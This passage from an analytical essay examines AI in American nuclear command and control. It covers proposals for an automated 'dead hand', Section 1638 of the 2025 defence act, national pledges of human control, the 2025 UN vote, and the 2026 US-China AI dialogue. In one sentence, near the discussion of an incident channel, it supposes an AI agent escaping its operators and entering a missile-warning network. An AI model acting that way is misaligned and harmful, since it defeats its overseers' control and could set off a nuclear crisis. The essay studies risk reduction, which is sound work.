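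Bluffing could also set off competitive cueing. In the first bluffing example, a rival that automated in response would have a 73% chance of reacting to a system that did not exist. A state's silence would not reassure its rival either, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. So a cautious rival might overestimate how far the other side had automated, whatever the other side said.

### The nearest test of imitation

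A separate question is whether news of a rival's automation makes people want to automate too. Horowitz examined a version of this question for autonomous weapons in general, using two survey experiments on the American public, in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Fear that other countries or non-state groups were developing such weapons made people significantly more supportive of the United States developing them.

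That result supports the idea of imitation, but it could also reflect a response to threat, since people might want the same weapons to defend themselves. The public also does not design nuclear command systems, and may be more cautious about a machine that could start a nuclear war than about an autonomous weapon on a battlefield.

An experiment could separate the two motives by independently varying whether the rival had automated its nuclear command and whether the participants' own country could survive a first strike. If news of the rival's system increased support for automation even when the country's submarines were safe, that would be good evidence of imitation. If it increased support only when the country's forces were vulnerable, threat would be the better explanation. The British experiments varied only the rival's automation, and they measured views on military spending and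 disarmament rather than on whether Britain should automate its own forces.

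## The United States since 2018: secure forces and pressure to keep up

The United States has less reason than Russia, China, North Korea or Pakistan to automate retaliation. It always has missile submarines at sea and, as far as the public record shows, no rival can track them. But it is replacing much of its nuclear command system, and its commanders want the new one to use artificial intelligence. Two American deterrence specialists have gone further, calling for an American dead hand.

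### Why the United States can wait

As in the Cold War, American submarines could still retaliate after an attack destroyed the silos and bomber bases, so the president can wait for better evidence before responding. Airborne and dispersed command posts make it more likely that someone with authority would survive to give the order.

The United States is also strong in conventional war, so its president is unlikely to become desperate, and Schwartz and Horowitz think desperate leaders are the most tempted to automate a nuclear threat. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that militaries need AI most in conventional war. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped them keep track of a constantly changing battlefield. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are mostly aimed at large targets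 that planners chose long in advance.

Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, think Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not, according to ChinaTalk's summary of their view in *Nukes and AI*. The Cold War record makes this plausible. Moscow depended more than Washington on land-based missiles and on a few leaders whom one attack might have killed, and an automated chain of command would help with that weakness. But "needs" may be too strong, since Russia could instead give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, as American presidents did.

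American officers have also been wary of putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The Air Force's new bomber, the B-21, will carry both conventional and nuclear weapons, but the United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led Air Force Global Strike Command, said "I like the man in the loop", particularly for the nuclear mission. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* contrasts this wariness with speculation in Russian sources about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

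The decision fits the hypothesis that secure states avoid risky automation. An uncrewed bomber is attractive mainly because it can stay in the air longer, which matters less to a country with submarines at sea. But Rand's stated reason was that he wanted a person near the weapons, and an officer in a less secure country might feel the same way. The United States passed up a form of automation with the B-21, but its submarines may not have been the reason.

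### The promise of a human in the loop

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made it official policy to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that this was the first such policy among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

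McGuire first suggested a statement of this kind while working at the White House in mid-2021. In its final report that year, a national commission on AI had recommended restricting the use of AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. McGuire remembers Pentagon officials finding his idea strange and wondering why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had bigger issues to deal with.

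His account suggests that the Pentagon gave up little by making the promise, because nobody there was trying to automate the decision. The promise is therefore weak evidence that the United States would show restraint under pressure. A government that had lost confidence in its submarines would give up much more by keeping the same promise.

The promise also allows many uses of AI. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the policy as having no AI in nuclear command, control and communications. He expects AI to be used throughout the system and to be especially helpful in early warning. He thinks only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

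### Old equipment, late warning and two rivals

Much of the American command system is due for replacement, regardless of what rivals do. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes an architecture from the 1960s in which many analogue components are only now becoming digital. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate parts of it, according to Shanahan. Digital equipment can process information faster and exchange it more easily, but it gives hackers more to attack.

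This replacement would bring more software into nuclear command even if Russia and China had changed nothing, so it is not in itself evidence of competitive cueing. Bureaucracy may slow the replacement. Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, leads the modernisation, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations.

Rivals do influence what the new system must withstand. Russia and China are developing weapons that could attack the satellites the United States uses for warning and communication, and Russia may be planning to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit. An attack on these satellites could delay or block an order even if every submarine survived. The system also has to distinguish between more kinds of launches than its designers expected. Hays gives the examples of Israel intercepting Houthi missiles in space and India and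 Pakistan exchanging large amounts of conventional fire.

Specialists disagree about whether new weapons shorten warning. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide vehicles, which are launched by rocket and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide because radars detect them late. O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argues in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle gives leaders more time because it is slower than an ordinary missile over a long route.

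Both may be right, because different sensors detect the weapon at different times. A satellite can detect the heat of the rocket at launch, whatever the rocket carries. Ground radar, which confirms the attack and helps predict its targets, cannot detect objects below the horizon. It can detect an object 1,000 km above the Earth from about 3,400 km away, but one gliding at 50 km from only about 800 km away. If both objects travel at 6 km a second, a radar near the target would detect the first about nine minutes before impact and the second about two minutes before.

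The president would therefore still learn of the launch early but might get confirmation too late to act on it. Automating the response would not solve this problem, because software would have to act on the same unconfirmed report. Satellites that could follow the weapon in flight would help more.

China's growing arsenal also puts pressure on the United States, which now has to deter two large nuclear rivals. Aiming two warheads at each of the 450 American silos would take 900, and New START allowed Russia alone 1,550, so a second large rival adds relatively little to the danger facing the silos. It matters more because the United States would need enough warheads left after a war with one rival to deter the other, and faster software would not increase the number left.

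Congress has also protected land-based missiles, the part of the force that benefits most from a fast response. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 permanently requires the Air Force to deploy at least 400 of these missiles and keep at least 450 launch facilities. As long as the missiles stay in fixed silos, planners will have a reason to favour launching them before enemy warheads arrive.

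### The argument from rivals' use of AI

A different argument for AI in the American system is that rivals will use it. AI Frontiers quotes the claim in the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future". The article contrasts the AI race with older arms races, in which a country could fall behind and still deter its rival. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against an American stockpile of 3,700. Leaders who believe that coming second in AI means total defeat may want to imitate a rival's programme even when their own nuclear forces are safe.

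There is little public evidence that China has an automated nuclear command programme for the United States to match. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. China might not advertise its most secret projects, so this does not rule out such a programme. But the United States has overestimated rivals before. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles.

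### What Strategic Command wants from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and for computing platforms that could handle different levels of classified information, and said new digital engineering tools could help bring AI into "the nuclear systems architecture". He repeated the 2022 promise of a human in the loop almost word for word, so he was still treating it as policy two months after the change of administration. In January 2026, Hays was still using the 2022 review to define the functions of American nuclear command.

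Shanahan wrote later that year that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, although he thought AI was likely to enter them over the next decade. Cotton's remark about the architecture looks like some evidence of that intention. Shanahan quoted other parts of Cotton's testimony but not that remark. Cotton may have meant tools for planning and maintenance rather than software that assesses an attack, which would make the two statements compatible.

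Cotton said that keeping a human in the loop would help the United States adopt AI as widely as possible and "maintain our edge over our adversaries", according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*. Because an edge is measured against a rival, the phrase suggests imitation and competition for its own sake more than a response to a threat. But one phrase from a speech cannot establish why the military is buying AI, particularly when replacing old equipment already gives it a reason.

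Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that the Pentagon is replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers while modernising command systems and integrating AI and autonomous systems. At the command's annual Deterrence Symposium, Admiral Richard Correll, a later commander, called this a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort. Software decisions made during this period could therefore stay in place for decades.

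The clearest examples of planned AI are in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. AI could also look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault.

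O'Brien, a critic of automated launch, gives a historical reason for wanting such help. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads, then unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the photographs together could have shown them.

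Software that connected the evidence in time might have made those commanders more cautious, but it could also make a mistaken assessment look well supported. Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. To illustrate the danger of acting on flawed intelligence, she cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. The American military was using AI to identify targets in that war.

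### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated response system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). Their argument has four main premises:

1. To deter an attack, the United States must convince an enemy that it can detect the attack, decide on a response and send the order in time.
2. New Russian and Chinese weapons may leave too little time for this.
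3. Every other remedy has serious drawbacks.
4. AI could detect the attack and carry out responses that the president had chosen in advance.

A critic can agree that the United States must be able to retaliate but deny that it must do so quickly. Submarines could wait hours for an order. O'Brien suggests that they could also carry a letter of last resort, as British submarines do, in case the order never came. Lowther and McGiffin object that a first strike would kill many Americans, destroy some weapons and possibly decapitate the government. But a faster response could not stop warheads already in flight, so it could save lives only by destroying weapons that the enemy had not yet fired or by deterring the attack.

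Their estimate of the time available starts from the most dangerous case. They quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At Mach 5, about 1.5 km a second at high altitude, it would travel roughly 540 km in that time. A missile launched from a submarine off the Atlantic coast could therefore hit Washington within six minutes. It would need more than 14 minutes to reach Strategic Command's headquarters near Omaha, which is about 1,300 km from the nearest coast.

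The six-minute attack therefore mainly threatens the president and other leaders in the capital. O'Brien points out that Washington has been vulnerable to submarine-launched cruise missiles for decades, and that the government prepared for this by dispersing its leaders. He also doubts that Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo, changes much. It cannot reach Omaha, which is inland, and although it could attack a submarine base, it would miss the submarines already at sea.

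Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to automation. The United States could put land-based missiles on roads and railways so that more would survive, but this would require radical changes to a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years. It could strike first when intelligence showed an imminent attack, which they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place nuclear missiles near its rivals' territory, giving them as little warning as it had, hoping they would agree to arms control. They admitted that this last plan could start a race if a country such as China refused to take part.

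When discussing survivable forces, they emphasised mobile land-based missiles and did not consider the American missile submarines already at sea. O'Brien also lists cheaper remedies that they left out, including more mobile command posts, backup communications and making sure that the next Air Force One can refuel in flight. Refuelling would give the president several more hours in a safe place.

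The premise about AI is the hardest to defend, and Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged some of its problems. They noted that the champion Go program had learned by playing repeatedly, which is impossible with nuclear war. They expected AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". O'Brien adds that a Go program always has complete information about the board. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and attack the networks that carry their data.

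Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After taking office, a president would study possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response on its own. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy it was on.

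This closely resembles the preset response that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1981, but with newer software to recognise the attack. Both schemes could launch before anything had exploded.

To prevent false alarms, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment. Suppose there are three, each of which detects 95% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular harmless event for an attack. If their errors are independent, all three will mistake the harmless event for an attack only once in a million cases, but they will all detect a real attack only about 86% of the time. In the other 14%, at least one will miss the attack, and a person will have to step in during the few minutes the system was supposed to save.

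The errors might not be independent either. Algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could all misclassify a weapon that the simulations left out. Even if their outputs matched, a later fault could corrupt the result, as a faulty circuit did to NORAD's combined warning data in 1980.

Political leaders may not want the system in any case. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would surrender the most important decision of his or her life, and that proposing to do so would end an elected politician's career. It reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Lowther and McGiffin counter that nobody knows whether a president would agree to choose responses beforehand, since none has had the option. They also warn that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision without practice. Regular exercises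 would address this without a dead hand.

### What Section 1638 binds

Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Congress stated its opinion that AI could improve early warning, secure communications, planning and the modelling of nuclear weapons, provided that it does not make them easier to compromise. The section also makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

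Officials who ignored this policy would be acting against a law, and Congress could question them about it. But Section 1638 contains no penalty, reporting requirement or ban on spending, and it does not define AI. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, made the stronger claim in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensured final authorisation would remain under human control.

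Section 1638 is also narrower than the 2022 promise, which covered actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. The law requires human action only in carrying out the decision, so software could estimate the likelihood of an attack or rank possible responses without conflicting with the law's principle. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know when AI has shaped the intelligence they receive, and recommends that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

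Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode appears to conflict with the law, because nobody would have to act between the warning and the order to launch. Its supporters could argue that the president had taken a positive human action by switching the system on, since the law does not specify when that action must happen. A dead hand built from simple hand-written rules might fall outside the policy if officials decided that such rules were not AI.

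Later legislation has not clearly settled these questions. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, one of which sets up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions lists none on AI in nuclear command. Another section, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*, covers AI research at the agency that maintains American warheads and lets it support other national security AI programmes if those programmes pay the full cost and do not interfere with its nuclear work.

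A Senate committee has since approved stronger language, though committee approval does not make it law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the text would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Because it mentions autonomy as well as AI, it would be harder to avoid by automating the decision with hand-written rules. It leaves out the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

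### American forces as a cue to others

The United States can give less secure states a reason to automate even if it does not automate its own launch decisions. Avangard and Poseidon, two of the Russian weapons that Lowther and McGiffin cited as reasons for an American dead hand, were responses to American forces. O'Brien traces them to Russia's fear of an American first strike, and Putin presented them as ways to get past American missile defences. Golden Dome, the much larger missile defence now planned, could lead Russia to build more such weapons, which could in turn prompt new calls for an American dead hand.

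New American cruise missiles could have a similar effect on China. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to deliver some sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles by September 2032, two years before the existing deadline for the weapon to enter service. Lowther and McGiffin discussed putting nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines as a way to reduce rivals' warning time. Congress may have had other reasons, but Chinese planners who already worry about missing an attack will have to prepare for a weapon that is hard to detect. They could respond by making their warning system more sensitive or keeping more missiles ready to launch.

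Defensive software can look threatening to rivals. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to combine satellite and radar data to identify missile threats, which could help American officers recognise a false alarm. Similar software could help find mobile launchers before they fire, and Russian or Chinese officials could not reliably tell which task the Americans were using it for.

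## 2022 to today: pledges of human control as signals to rivals

If one state's automation can frighten a rival into automating, a promise not to automate might reassure the rival. Several nuclear powers have made such promises since 2022, but they differ in scope and none is a treaty.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. According to the text printed in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, each also said it would maintain and strengthen its national measures to prevent unauthorised or unintended use. The declaration did not mention automated launch, which could cause such use.

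In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The American Nuclear Posture Review contained much the same promise later that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

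China agreed to a narrower pledge. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An opinion article, Ta Nea's *Η απειλή των πυρηνικών όπλων στα χρόνια της ΑΙ* (2025), says this line took more than a year to negotiate, so Dean's public appeal came during the negotiations. Early in the talks, Chinese delegates in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability.

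China's statement is the best example of restraint by one nuclear power leading to restraint by another. But it came from long bargaining, and there is no sign that China gave up any system or plan in order to make it. The newspaper also describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is much broader than what the two presidents said.

Russia has made no comparable public promise and, according to Ta Nea, has opposed similar wording in international bodies. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise to keep them under human control.

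### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The adopted text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry out those policies.

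The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. That term often means only the five states the NPT recognises, so the statement may not cover India and Pakistan. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists eight opponents in the earlier committee vote, and neither country is among them.

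| State | Public position on human control | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Against |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia | No specific pledge known | Against |
| North Korea | Law orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers nuclear command | Against |
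| Israel | No pledge known | Against |
| India | No specific pledge known | Not among the opponents in committee |
| Pakistan | Has warned the UN that AI could cause miscalculation and accidents | Not among the opponents in committee |

The United States, Britain and France thus voted against a demand that resembles their own policy. The United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records the American delegate referring others to a joint explanation that France had delivered on several nuclear resolutions. The three governments may have objected to the resolution's coverage of whole systems, its request that they publish their procedures, or its language on disarmament, so a vote against it is poor evidence that a government wants to automate.

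Three countries explained their positions at that meeting. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear states, which rejected it anyway. Switzerland also voted in favour, but thought the text neglected what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and said too little about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities.

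The United States had also turned against broader UN efforts on military AI. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea opposed a general resolution on the subject in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States joined them in opposing its successor. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American objection that the new resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

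That second resolution nevertheless led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). A month earlier, the NPT's review conference had ended without agreement, even though the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House.

The UN General Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session, but there is no sign yet of a follow-up resolution. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

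### What the wording allows

The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could still use software to determine whether an attack was under way, estimate the certainty of that finding, plan possible responses and recommend one. A president with six minutes to choose among three options prepared by software would still meet the statement's requirement of human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that such lists of options could leave out responses that people would have thought of.

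The 2022 working paper also covers actions that inform a decision, but it allows AI to be used in those actions and lets each government decide which of them are "critical". If an officer glanced at a screen and approved a computer's assessment, that might count as human involvement.

Governments may mean different things by nuclear command, control and communications. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems in China, while in the United States it also covers infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and managing forces. States also disagree about whether human control means a person must approve each step or only be able to stop it.

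Several of the most worrying arrangements in this history would comply with the Biden-Xi wording. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, left the final step to duty officers. North Korea could carry out its "automatic" strike through officers following a plan. Launch on warning would also comply if a leader gives the order, even if the warning is false and the leader has no time to check it. The wording clearly rules out only a machine that decides to launch by itself, which no state is known to have deployed.

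### Why a promise may not reassure a rival

Ta Nea's article points out that inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles. If they watched an officer turn a key in an exercise, they still could not tell whether the software had a second mode for wartime, or whether the officer would question its advice in a real crisis. Even if they were given access to the code, the owner could change it after they left.

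An example with invented figures shows how little an unverified pledge of human control should reassure a rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has secretly automated its launch decision. Suppose also that 90% of states without such a system would sign the pledge, and that 70% of states with one would sign too, because lying carries little risk. A signature then lowers the government's estimate only from 20% to about 16%. If signing also required admitting inspectors, and only 10% of states with the system would take that risk, a signature would lower the estimate to about 3%, provided states without the system still signed as often.

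A promise also has to outlast the government that made it. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks with China, but that the team did not seem particularly interested. The 2022 promise remained in place after the change of president, at least for a time.

The states most tempted to automate also have the least reason to pledge human control. A country with submarines that nobody can find gives up almost nothing by promising that a person will always decide, but a country that fears decapitation would be promising to keep depending on a few people, which is the weakness an attacker would exploit. Kim Jong Un's law is meant to convince South Korea and the United States that killing him would not prevent retaliation, and promising that only he could order a strike would undermine that message. He could promise human control more safely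 if he had delegated authority to his officers.

No pledge is publicly known to have stopped or changed a weapons or command programme. The American promise of 2022 probably helped lead to Section 1638, the law on AI and nuclear safeguards, but American commanders have kept looking for ways to use AI in the work surrounding a nuclear launch decision. A pledge could have discouraged a secret proposal. It may also help officials who oppose automation win an argument later, when their government is under more pressure than when it made the pledge.

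### The American-Chinese dialogue

The Trump administration returned to AI talks with China in 2026 largely because Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to start a dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At another summit in late September, the two leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents.

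In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for such a channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments must then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

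If an AI agent escaped its operators and got into a country's missile-warning network, that country might assume that a rival government was preparing a first strike. A prompt message from the rival could correct that mistake. It would be less convincing in a severe crisis, when a government that really was attacking would have strong reason to send the same message.

The talks had begun by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He said they were still establishing the incident channel.

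Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. This rule is broader than the 2024 statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it calls for human involvement rather than control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. "SI", short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.

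The same day, Trump, Xi and Putin signed a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with it. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Bessent also mentioned a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons. Of everything announced that autumn, an agreement to contain that growth would do the most to ease the fears that make automation attractive, but it is also the least developed.

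### Proposals that address the fear itself

Limits on missile defence would give Russia and China a better reason for restraint than another statement about human control. In May 2025 the two governments jointly condemned Golden Dome and plans to disable missiles before launch, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. In the earlier example, defences that could stop 50 of a country's 60 surviving warheads let only ten through. If a limit meant the defences could stop only 20, 40 would get through. Without the limit, the country would need 90 surviving warheads to get 40 through.

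Such a limit would also be easier to check than a promise about software, because other countries can track interceptors in orbit. The main obstacle is political, since the United States would have to restrict a programme that its president has championed, and it blames its rivals for the lack of progress. At the UN in November 2025, its delegate said that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control, citing China's rapid build-up and Russia's Poseidon test. China rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

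Governments could agree on numbers of warheads or on where to station missiles, but counterforce is harder to limit. The satellites and software used to find mobile launchers also have conventional uses, and an inspector could not easily tell which targets they were being used to find.

Promises not to attack nuclear command systems would address decapitation most directly. India and Pakistan signed a related agreement in 1988, under which they exchange lists of nuclear facilities that neither may attack. Those lists cover places such as reactors, but a list of secret command posts would show an enemy where to strike, so a similar promise would have to cover command systems in general. Such a promise would be nearly impossible to verify in cyberspace, where a spy who gets into a network to read messages may also be able to block them. South Korea would have a particular reason to refuse,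 because it deters North Korea partly by threatening its leaders.

The Arms Control Association's editorial proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also recommends that nuclear states abandon plans for prompt retaliation. A state with secure submarines could abandon those plans alone, and its rivals would have less reason to fear that it would launch because of a false alarm. But a state that expected to lose its missiles on the ground would give up one of its few protections, unless the threat to those missiles also shrank.

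A frightened government would have to concede much less in exchanges on testing. Perry World House argues that the commercial origins of AI make agreement easier, because companies have already published some of their standards and testing methods. It also thinks people exaggerate the problem of rapid technical change, since armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Governments could compare how they test warning software for false alarms without revealing the results for their own systems. They could also publish accounts of old failures, as American senators did after the false alarms of 1980. They would be more reluctant to describe an unfixed fault, because an enemy could exploit it.

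Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement set out how warships should signal their intentions and banned them from simulating attacks on each other, and naval officers from both sides met regularly to review complaints. A version for autonomous systems might set rules for underwater drones near missile submarines, or require a state to say quickly when it had lost control of one. It would leave both sides' weapons and missile defences in place. Like the Cold War agreement, it could work between governments that distrusted each other, because each could see whether the other's vessels were following the rules.
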